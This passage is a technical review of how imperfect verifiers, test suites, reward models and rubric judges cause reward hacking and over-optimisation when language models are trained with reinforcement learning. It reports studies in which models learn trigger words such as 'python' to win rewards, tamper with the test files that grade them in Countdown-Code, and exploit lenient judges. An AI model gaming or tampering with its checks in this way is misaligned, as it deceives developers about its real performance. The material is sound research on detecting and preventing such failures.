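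All of this assumes that the verifier's errors are independent once r* is fixed. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) questions that assumption for answers to the same prompt. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a verifier's failures within groups of eight. By Kish's formula for correlated samples, eight failures with that correlation carry as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Some of the correlation may just reflect prompt difficulty. But a rule that rejects a correct answer for its formatting will also reject other correct answers with the same formatting, and a model can learn from that pattern.

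### Systematic errors: delay, plateau or collapse

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if, for a given r*, it does not depend on the prompt or the output, and systematic if it does. A verifier that accepts a random fifth of wrong answers makes random errors, while one that accepts every wrong answer containing a certain word makes systematic errors. The second verifier's false positive rate rises if the model learns to use that word.

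Egashira and colleagues studied both kinds of error on long sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can always check whether an answer is right. They trained two open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base, for up to 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The models got about 20% of the sums right at the start and reached about 90% when trained with a perfect verifier. The researchers then built one error pattern at a time into the verifier.

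| Error pattern | Typical outcome |
|---|---|
| Random flips, at 20% or 50% | Delay: slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects right answers in a common mathematical format | Delay |
| Rejects right answers written in English | Longer delay |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the true value | Plateau: learning stops early |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Collapse: accuracy falls close to zero |

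The false negatives did surprisingly little harm. When the verifier rejected English, the false negative rate started near 1, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then learned arithmetic. OLMo fooled the language detector by padding its answers with repeated English words. False negatives only slow learning when the model can avoid them by changing how it writes its answers, but they stop learning in a domain when they cover all of it, as with the incomplete key described earlier.

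False positives did lasting damage. In figures Gupta and Joshi extract from the study, a model trained with the perfect verifier got 85.6% of sums right on the first attempt, compared with 64.3% for one trained with the "Certainly" error and 0.6% for one trained with the "python" error.

When the verifier accepted answers close to the true value, its false positive rate rose to nearly 1 within about 50 steps. After that, almost every output in a group earned the same reward. Learning plateaued because GRPO relies on reward differences within a group. The model kept the arithmetic it had already learned.

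The collapse happened even though the verifier still accepted every right answer. At the start of training, a model that works through a sum earns 0.2 on average, while any output containing "python" earns 1. Training therefore favours the word, which also affects how the model answers. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it at the front and mostly carried on with correct working. With "python", it wrote code it could not run and made up the result. One such output gave −33.054 for the sum above, whose answer is 79.637.

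Egashira and colleagues measured this difference using conditional advantage. They computed the advantage each of the untrained model's outputs would have under a perfect verifier, then averaged it over the outputs that contained the trigger. A positive value means that outputs with the trigger are better than average. They then repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases as triggers. Common phrases led to collapse when their conditional advantage was negative and to a plateau when it was positive. Rare phrases with a positive value could still spread, because the model learned them along with correct answers, while those with a negative value died out. Each phrase had only one training run, so the overall pattern is better supported than the result for any single phrase.

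The initial error rate doesn't show whether the model can learn to exploit the errors. Suppose 5% of the wrong outputs contain "python" when training begins. The false positive rate is then 5% and J is 0.95, for which the random-error theory predicts almost undisturbed learning. But the derivation of J assumes that every wrong output has the same chance of a reward. Here, wrong outputs containing "python" are always rewarded, and the model can learn to include the word on every prompt.

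Egashira and colleagues also took the verifier that accepted answers within a certain distance of the true value and halved its range, so that it accepted only answers above the true value or only answers below it. The new verifier made strictly fewer errors at the start, but the models ended up worse, especially OLMo. This is probably because one-sided errors reward the model for consistently overestimating or underestimating, while errors on both sides don't favour either direction.

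When a perfect verifier was used on one step in ten, some runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the model kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working.

The researchers invented these errors for a single arithmetic task. The results show what systematic false positives can do, but not how often the errors of a verifier in actual use have a trigger that is as easy to exploit.

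### A preregistered test of leaky test suites

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied naturally occurring reward errors. MBPP, a widely used set of short Python tasks, comes with about three tests per task, and some wrong programs pass them all. Such a program earns the reward every time it appears, so the error doesn't average out over training as a randomly flipped reward would. A later project, MBPP+, added about 105 automatically generated tests per task.

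The experiment had two arms, identical except for the reward. The model was rewarded for passing the original tests in the leaky arm and the extra tests in the hardened arm. In both arms, Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on the same 250 tasks for 400 steps, with five seeds per arm and no KL penalty. Zhang then scored both arms with extra tests on 292 other tasks, drawn from MBPP and a second collection, HumanEval+. The difference between the arms' scores is a performance gap, with the extra tests as the criterion.

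Before any of these runs, Zhang fixed the task split, the number of seeds and steps, and the criterion for harmlessness. The leaky tests would count as harmless if a one-sided 95% upper bound on the performance gap was below 1.5 points and false positives did not make up a growing share of the rewarded programs. A real difference can easily go undetected with five seeds, and without a margin fixed in advance, a researcher might be tempted to report that null result as evidence of no harm.

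The performance gap was 0.20 points, with an upper bound of 0.75, and the share of false positives did not grow, so both conditions were met. But the leaky arm received 8.37 points more training reward than the hardened arm. A developer watching the reward would have seen a sizeable advantage that did not appear on new tasks.

The margin is wide, however, relative to how little the models learned. Both arms gained 2.3 to 2.9 points on the held-out MBPP tasks and 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval+. The experiment can't exclude a loss of 0.75 points, which would be between a quarter and a half of those gains. Zhang says that true gaps between about 0.2 and 1.5 points would not be reliably detectable, and makes no claim about larger models or longer tasks.

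The average might also hide damage on particular tasks. On the 47 held-out tasks whose original tests were leaky, the hardened arm finished 1.60 points ahead. But Zhang chose that comparison after seeing the data, and when the experiment was repeated with deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct, the hardened arm finished 1.39 points behind. The overall result was more consistent, with the upper bound on the overall gap again below 1.5 points in that repeat and in another with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

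These false positives did not spread as "python" did, apparently because the leaky tests rewarded many unrelated mistakes and no single habit would have earned the reward across tasks. On the task that contributed the most, all 55 of the programs confirmed as wrong were different from one another. In about 12% of the groups where any program passed the original tests, every passing program failed the extra ones, so all the positive advantage went to false positives. But the wrong programs already appeared in samples from the untrained models, and Zhang found no sign that training made the model better at producing them. Preregistered runs of 800 steps on the two other models showed no growth either, although those on the Llama model could have missed a modest rise.

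Zhang could also predict where the false positives would occur. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and, among those that passed the original tests, recorded the share that failed the extra ones. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false positives among the programs rewarded in training. In this experiment, however, predicting where wrong programs would earn reward did little to predict how much the model would be harmed.

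The extra tests also contain errors. Zhang's first two attempts to validate the false-positive labels failed by preregistered standards because many verdicts depended on defects in the tests. Zhang then examined all 2,821 rewarded false positives from the main experiment and confirmed that 47.6% were wrong, with an interval from 36.4% to 60.5%. Most of the others were due to faulty tests, invalid inputs, differing conventions or time limits. Fewer wrong solutions were therefore rewarded than the raw disagreement between the test suites implied, which may partly explain why rewarding them did so little harm.

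### Errors that are harmless or helpful

Even a persistent error on a likely output can speed learning up. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show this for policy gradient methods, the family to which GRPO belongs. In their simplest model, each output has an internal score, and outputs with higher scores are more probable. Training on the exact average reward changes an output's score at the rate

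push = probability of the output × (its reward − the policy's average reward)

Training raises the probability of a high-reward output only slowly if the policy rarely produces it. Suppose a prompt has three possible outputs with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, as in one of Shang and colleagues' simulations, and the best one starts at a probability of 1%. The proxy wrongly gives the mediocre output a reward of −1 instead of 0.8.

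| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Push, true reward | Proxy reward | Push, proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.01 | 1 | +0.009 | 1 | +0.020 |
| Mediocre | 0.60 | 0.8 | +0.420 | −1 | −0.012 |
| Bad | 0.39 | −1 | −0.429 | −1 | −0.008 |

Under the true reward, the policy's average is 0.10, so the best and the mediocre output are both above average. But the mediocre output is 60 times as likely, and its push is about 47 times as strong. Because probabilities must sum to one, an output becomes more likely only if its push exceeds the probability-weighted average of all three, here 0.085. The best output's push is below that, so its probability falls despite its having the highest reward. As the policy moves towards the mediocre output, its average reward approaches 0.8, and the best output has an advantage of only 0.2 and a tiny probability. The policy can then take a very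 long time to shift to the best output, and Shang and colleagues prove that this delay grows without limit as the best output's starting probability shrinks.

Under the proxy, the average reward is −0.98 and only the best output scores above it, so the best output's probability rises from the first step. With real sampling, this would still depend on chance, because 85% of groups of 16 would contain no best output.

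Shang and colleagues classify reward errors by the same reasoning. An error is harmful if it gives a bad output a higher reward than the best one, which is how reward hacking usually arises. It can also be harmful if it gives a middling reward to a bad output that the policy is likely to produce, because the policy may stop improving once it favors that output. An error is mostly harmless if the wrong reward is below the policy's starting average, because the output then gains no probability. The exception is when that output is actually the best one. An error is also harmless if the policy almost never produces the output.

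The rare phrases that spread in the arithmetic experiment seem to contradict that last claim, but the proof covers only a single prompt and a fixed length of training. It also requires a starting probability that shrinks exponentially as that length grows. In the full version of the model, rewarded outputs also raise the probability of outputs that resemble them, so a phrase that often accompanies correct answers could become more common along with them.

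A helpful error of this type requires an output of middling true value. If the criterion is only right or wrong, no output has one, but a proxy can still give some outputs a middling reward through partial credit. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise. When one instruction was much easier at the start, the model trained with partial credit could end up learning only that one, while the model trained with the all-or-nothing reward could learn both. When the two were about equally hard, both rewards tended to work. In some cases with instructions of unequal difficulty, partial credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed, presumably because the model followed both instructions too rarely to get any reward.

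### Judging a proxy by its error rate

Partial credit can stop a model from learning half the task, even though it never places a half-right response above a fully right one and so would get a perfect score for ranking right responses above wrong ones. The proxy in the three-output example fails to rank the mediocre output above the bad one, but it trains the better policy. Unlike an error rate, training weights each mistake by how often the policy produces the output and how far the reward is from the policy's current average, and it adds up mistakes that involve the same habit across prompts.

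An error rate must therefore be reported with the policy it applies to. Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers report false positive and false negative rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. In the arithmetic runs, the false positive rate rose from low to nearly 1, so measuring at both points would expose a trigger that the model has learned. But the second measurement would come too late to choose a different verifier. Before training, the most useful check is probably to look at what the accepted wrong outputs have in common, and whether outputs with that feature are better or worse than the rest.

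Shang and colleagues tried to build this kind of information into a single number, a version of ranking accuracy that ignores a misranking when the worse outputs still get a reward below the policy's average. They trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, and used another reward model as the criterion. The adjusted measure usually predicted the gain on the criterion better than ordinary ranking accuracy did, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The theory suggests also weighting each comparison by how likely the policy was to write the outputs, but this did not consistently help.

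## How the gap grows as training continues

The score gap changes throughout a training run because the policy's outputs change, and the proxy's error rates change with them. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), the share of outputs that passed the training check climbed to 86%, while the share that passed the evaluation check peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%. Researchers call this rise and fall reward over-optimisation. A developer who stopped near step 100 would have kept a model that passed the evaluation check about four times as often as the final one.

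The training log doesn't show when performance on the evaluation criterion starts to fall. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that the mean reward from a yes-or-no check depends only on the total share of outputs accepted, whether right or wrong. If right answers fall from 40% to 30% of outputs while wrong but accepted ones rise from 10% to 50%, the mean reward rises from 0.5 to 0.8. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) warns that the decline may begin while the proxy reward is still improving, so waiting for it to level off doesn't help either.

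### Distance from the starting model

Training steps are a poor scale for comparing runs, since a higher learning rate changes the policy more per step. Researchers often use the KL divergence from the starting model instead:

KL = average of log(probability under the trained policy / probability under the starting model)

The average is over the trained policy's own outputs, and log is the natural logarithm. If the trained policy makes each output it produces 20 times as likely as before, the KL divergence is log 20, or about 3.

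For small changes, doubling the change in the policy's log-probabilities quadruples the KL divergence, so its square root, d = √KL, behaves more like an ordinary distance. Picking the best of n outputs also changes how likely each output is, so best-of-n sampling has a distance too. Its KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives d = 2.4 for n = 1,000 and d = 3.2 for n = 60,000.

### A large reward model as the criterion

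Gao, Schulman and Hilton ran the standard experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting human judgements for every point on many curves would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" reward model, as the criterion. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO without a KL penalty, and scored the results with the gold model.

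The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With the starting model's score set to zero, two formulas fitted the gold scores well:

best-of-n sampling: C(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: C(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β both depend on the proxy, with α reflecting how fast the gold score improves early on and β reflecting how strongly the proxy's errors later reduce it.

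The best-of-n formula has better support than the reinforcement learning formula. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They chose the reinforcement learning formula by trying several on the data, and it can't be right close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β). If α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 148 outputs, and returns to its starting level at d = 4.

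For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β. It is zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at

d = e^(α/β − 1), with height β·d

and the score is back at zero at e times that distance. The next table uses the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.5, and assumes that the proxy score rises by 1.2 per unit of distance. A straight line is only roughly right, since Gao and colleagues found no good formula for the proxy scores.

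| Distance d | KL | Proxy score | Gold score | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.40 | 1.31 | 1.09 |
| 2.72 (peak) | 7.4 | 3.26 | 1.36 | 1.90 |
| 4 | 16 | 4.80 | 1.23 | 3.57 |
| 6 | 36 | 7.20 | 0.62 | 6.58 |
| 7.39 | 54.6 | 8.87 | 0.00 | 8.87 |

The score gap widens from the first row, even while the model is still improving, so a growing gap is not a sign that training should stop. Between d = 2 and d = 4, the gold score hardly changes, but the gap more than triples.

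Larger proxies had a smaller β, while α stayed nearly constant under reinforcement learning. Because β is in the exponent, a modest reduction in it greatly increases the safe distance. Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 in the example moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 to 20 and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79. More preference data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Policy size mattered little. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

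Random noise can't explain the fall, because in Wen and colleagues' model of independent, normally distributed noise, the expected gold score always rises with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

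That explanation suggests periodically training a new proxy on fresh outputs. If k proxies each cover a distance of d/k, and α and β stay the same, the formula gives a final gold score of d(α − β log d + β log k). In the example, going to d = 4 with one proxy yields 1.23, while using four proxies for one unit each yields 4.0. Gao and colleagues derived this gain but didn't test it. It can't hold for very large k, because each proxy would then cover a short distance, where the formula fails.

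The gold model has the same architecture as the proxies and makes its own mistakes, so the curves leave out any divergence between the gold model and what people want. They also show only the score gap, not the performance gap.

### What the KL penalty changed

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to λ times the KL divergence from the initial policy. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, which widened the gap between them. Gao and colleagues caution that the result may be sensitive to the training settings.

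*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result for newer models. Policies trained with penalty weights from 0 to 0.1 all ended in similar reward hacking. The explanation in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) is that a penalty limits how far the policy can move but leaves the faulty reward unchanged within that range. Several recent large training runs have used no penalty.

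In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a stronger penalty lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1% because it pulled the policy back towards the starting model's mix of right and wrong accepted answers, when training would otherwise have reached a better mix. Results also depend on which model the penalty is measured from. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) got better results by periodically replacing the reference model with the current policy than by keeping the original reference and weakening the penalty over time. So the claim that a penalty is only early stopping probably holds for a fixed reference, but not for every way of restraining the policy.

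### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Direct alignment methods, the best known of which is direct preference optimization (DPO), train the policy on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. They raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The lack of a separate proxy to exploit does not necessarily make these methods immune to over-optimisation.

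In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using three direct alignment methods and seven strengths of KL constraint. They measured performance by how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset. Performance rose and then fell as the models moved further from their starting point. Under loose constraints, the best results often came after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model moved furthest and deteriorated soonest, while the largest showed little or no decline with one of the methods, IPO.

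The formula d(α − β log d) also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, the form used for best-of-n, fitted about as well. The evidence that win rates rise and then fall is therefore stronger than the evidence for the formula's logarithmic term.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to gaps in the comparison data, which allow training to move probability to outputs that nobody has judged. Suppose there are three possible responses, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one for the second over the first. Any policy that makes the first two equally likely then fully satisfies the training objective. It can give them 50% each, or it can give them 1% each and put the other 98% on the third response, which does not appear in any comparison.

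### How much preference data a given distance needs

If the proxy is inaccurate where it lacks data, more data should allow the policy to move further. Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data but found no clean rule for its effect. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives one from a simple model in which the criterion scores of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

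Two limits apply. A policy with a KL divergence of at most K can gain no more than σ√(2K), which is why gains look roughly linear in d. The data set the other limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and carry no information about the rest, and the best of N normal draws is only about σ√(2 log N) above average. Together,

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), moving further can't raise the maximum gain. The useful KL budget therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data, and doubling the number of comparisons adds at most log 2, or about 0.7.

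Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of the amount of data, M, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached with each proxy. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Data clearly have steeply diminishing returns, but the exact form is less certain. Plain log M explained 99.0% of the variation, and with noisy labels it did slightly better than √(log M). Only the tests with larger proxies and noiseless labels favoured the square root.

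The result is a weaker guide to training than the formula suggests. These fits test the height of the peak, but a developer choosing a KL budget needs to know the KL divergence at which it occurs. Aouad and colleagues also increased the data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons each, so the benefit may come as much from the variety of prompts as from the number of comparisons. They optimised by selecting or reweighting existing outputs and did not train a policy. The formula also predicts that the criterion score will level off, but optimising real proxies often lowers it. Their proof that the limit is nearly attainable relies on an ideal proxy, which gives each response its expected criterion score given the data. Optimising such a proxy harder doesn't lower the expected criterion score.

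### An exact expression for the loss

The performance gap has a formula of its own, if training finds the best possible trade-off between reward and KL penalty. That ideal policy multiplies the starting probability of each output by e^(reward/λ) and rescales the results to sum to one. In Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, the difference between the proxy reward and the criterion reward C of an output is its residual, N. They prove that

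performance gap = Cov(C, w · (1 − e^(N/λ) / E*[e^(N/λ)]))

Cov is the covariance over the starting model's outputs, and E* is the average under the criterion-trained policy. Training on the criterion multiplies an output's probability by w = e^(C/λ)/E[e^(C/λ)]. Training on the proxy multiplies it by a further factor, e^(N/λ)/E*[e^(N/λ)], and the gap is large when this factor tends to be larger for outputs with low criterion scores. A residual N that is the same for every output cancels out of this factor.

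The exponential makes rare, large errors in the proxy dangerous. Suppose the starting model gives a good answer 50% of the time, a bad answer 49% of the time and an exploit 1% of the time. A good answer scores 1 on both the criterion and the proxy, a bad answer scores 0 on both, and an exploit scores 0 on the criterion but 2 on the proxy.

| Penalty λ | Proxy reward, proxy-trained | Criterion score, proxy-trained | Criterion score, criterion-trained | Performance gap |
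|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 1.01 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 1.51 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Weakening the penalty reproduces the rise and fall of the gold score. Training multiplies the exploit's probability relative to the bad answer's by e² ≈ 7 at λ = 1 and by e²⁰ ≈ 500 million at λ = 0.1. The proxy's root-mean-square error on the starting model's outputs is 0.2 in every row. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove that the performance gap is at most the product of this error, the spread of the criterion scores, and a constant that depends on λ. Because of that dependence, a small error before training guarantees little once the penalty is weak.

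If two policies are trained at the same λ and the proxy is exactly twice the criterion, the proxy-trained policy scores higher on the criterion than the criterion-trained one, because doubling the reward is equivalent to halving the penalty. A performance gap measured at equal λ therefore reflects the proxy's scale as well as its accuracy.

The formula describes ideal optimisation, which actual training may not approach. In experiments on summarisation and safety, best-of-n sampling came close to the theoretical limit on reward for a given KL divergence, but PPO and GRPO fell well short of it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues say their analysis assumes that proxy errors average out across reward models. Their result that averaging many reward models shrinks the gap depends on this assumption, but the formula for the gap doesn't.

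### Countdown-Code: both rewards exact

The criterion in the gold-model experiments is an imperfect model, but in *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task where a program can compute both rewards exactly. The model must combine all the numbers it is given by arithmetic to reach a target. It submits both its solution and the file that tests it. The proxy reward is for passing the test, so the model can earn it by tampering with the test or the problem. The true reward, which training never uses, depends on whether the submitted expression solves the original puzzle. The share of outputs that pass the test without solving the puzzle is effectively the score gap, since a correct solution fails the test only if the model has broken something else.

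Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters directly with GRPO. The training reward diverged from the true reward in only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, whose true reward levelled off when the tampering began. The other six got better at the puzzles, even though they could have used the same loophole.

They then repeated the experiment after a common preparatory step, fine-tuning the models on about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. As developers often do, they had kept only solutions that passed the test, but about 1.2% of those had passed by tampering. The fine-tuned models still hardly ever tampered. Within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, however, several had begun to, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which had been safe before, reached tampering rates of 80–90% during training. This time the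 true reward fell as the proxy reward rose.

| Model | Fine-tuned first? | Tampering, most probable output | Tampering, sampled outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | yes | 96.3% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | no | 60.7% | 60.0% |

Llama-3.1-8B did not diverge in either experiment, and its tampering rate stayed near zero even after the contaminated fine-tuning. Khalifa and colleagues suggest its earlier training may explain this but did not test the idea. Two smaller models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, had tampering rates that stayed below 20%.

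A control run links the change to the tampered examples rather than to fine-tuning itself. When Khalifa and colleagues removed those examples and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct again, tampering stayed near zero and the true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any condition they tried on that model.

The smaller models' resistance could change with fine-tuning. In another test, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three 3-billion-parameter models on 2,000 solutions, of which 5%, 10% or 20% involved tampering. Llama-3.2-3B now reached a rate of about 80% at all three levels, and more contamination only got it there sooner. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% with 5% contamination, well below the 60% it had reached without fine-tuning, so the 95% of examples without tampering may have protected it. The count of two in eight is also uncertain, because repeated runs of one recipe differ in when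 hacking takes over, as *SimHack* (2026) notes.

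## Rewards given by language-model judges

In Countdown-Code, a program can compute both the training reward and the true reward. A program can't compute either one for a medical explanation or a research report, so developers often have another language model, the judge, score each answer against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria for that question.

### From a rubric to a reward

In the set-up that Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) study in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, each criterion has a weight, and the judge decides whether the answer meets it, yes or no. Then

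reward = total weight of the credited criteria / total weight of all criteria

If a criterion describes something undesirable, the answer earns its weight by avoiding it. GRPO uses the resulting number like any other reward.

Suppose the question is whether ibuprofen is safe in pregnancy. The rubric gives 5 points for a warning against taking it from about week 20, 3 for naming paracetamol as the usual alternative, and 2 for advice to ask a doctor or midwife. One answer includes the warning and the advice but mentions only "other painkillers", so it should score 0.7 (7 of 10 points). If the judge counts "other painkillers" as naming paracetamol, the answer scores 1.0. Another answer meets all three criteria but also recommends a dangerous dose of paracetamol. A judge that applies the rubric correctly still gives it 1.0, because no criterion covers doses.

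These are separate sources of divergence, and with quality on the same scale they add up:

reward − quality = (reward − correct rubric score) + (correct rubric score − quality)

The first bracket contains the judge's errors, which a better judge can reduce. The second contains the rubric's omissions, which remain even if the judge applies the rubric perfectly.

### A weak and a strong training judge

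To measure the first bracket, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. In each domain, they compared two runs that differed only in the training judge. One used GPT-4o-mini, a cheap, weak judge, and the other used GPT-OSS-120B, which is stronger and more expensive. The evaluation criterion was a reference reward from a panel of three more capable judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which applied the same rubrics to the same answers. The panel's judges come from three model families, but OpenAI developed GPT-5.4 as well as both training judges.

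Before training, the researchers compared candidate judges' verdicts with the panel's majority vote on the untrained model's answers to 1,000 prompts per domain. The table gives shares of all criteria.

| Judge | Domain | Agrees with panel | Wrongly credits | Wrongly rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medical | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Medical | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
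| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Medical | 61.9% | 37.1% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Science | 67.5% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Mahmoud and colleagues call the last two columns false positive and false negative rates, but these are shares of all criteria, so they are lower than the FPR and FNR used earlier. The untrained model's reference reward on medical prompts was 0.25, which suggests that it met roughly a quarter of the criteria. If so, GPT-4o-mini accepted about 14% of unmet medical criteria and rejected about 27% of met ones, which gives a Youden index of about 0.6. GPT-OSS-120B's index would be about 0.8.

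In the medical run with the weak judge, the reference reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak judge's reward kept rising. If the errors were random, an index of 0.6 would only have slowed learning. With the strong judge, the training reward and the reference reward stayed close.

Every 25 steps, the researchers also took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited on 300 test prompts and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel judges rejected.

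| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

These shares cover only new credits, so they don't mean that 65% of the final reward was unearned. They can also rise just because the model has stopped improving, since correct new credits then become rare while the judge's mistakes continue. The widening gap between the two rewards is better evidence of reward hacking. Using a larger policy did not help under the weak medical judge, where models with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points.

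The researchers then scored the medical models on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, using GPT-4.1 as the judge. The starting score was 21.4%. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at 29.3% and then fell to 27.7%, while the model trained with the strong judge finished at 31.6%. The final difference of 3.9 points resembles a performance gap, although neither model was trained on HealthBench's grading. Each score comes from a single training run, so chance may account for part of the difference.

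Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-5.4 and a smaller model to describe and sort all 53,447 wrongly credited criteria. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge gave credit when the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the judge inferred something the answer did not state, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or the general topic in place of the specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both judges and barely changed during training. The errors therefore show no sign of a single trick becoming dominant, as "python" did in the arithmetic experiment, although the categories are broad enough that one could go unnoticed.

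Grading every checkpoint with three expensive judges is often impractical, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample answers, and measure how much less probable those answers are under the same policy without the rubric. As this difference shrinks, the policy gets closer to what it would write if it knew the criteria. In all four runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the reference reward's peak. The weak judge's reward peaked at or near the end of training, so it gave no reason to stop earlier.

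### When the rubric leaves something out

For the second bracket, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge with the base model's answers on 500 prompts. The panel judges compared them once with the rubric and once without it. By majority vote, 432 prompts had a clear winner both times.

| | Without the rubric, base model better | Without the rubric, trained model better |
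|---|---|---|
| With the rubric, base model better | 51 | 8 |
| With the rubric, trained model better | 304 | 69 |

The judges preferred the trained model on 86% of these prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the base model on 82% when they didn't. (The paper's text gives the second figure as 78.4%, which doesn't match these counts.) On a seven-point scale, the judges without the rubric rated the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 2.91 lower for conciseness and 1.02 lower overall.

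One possible explanation is the content of the rubrics. Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. It is much easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it could go wrong. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, with the largest rise for safety disclaimers. The share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Answers that met more inclusion criteria also contained more false claims, but not a higher proportion of them, so the extra errors seem to come from making more claims. This evidence is correlational, since nobody retrained the model on rebalanced rubrics.

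The judges without the rubric still had instructions in their prompt to rate conciseness and to score a response listing many items with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. This is a reasonable view of quality, but it penalises the kind of answer that the training produced, so another prompt might have led to a weaker preference for the base model.

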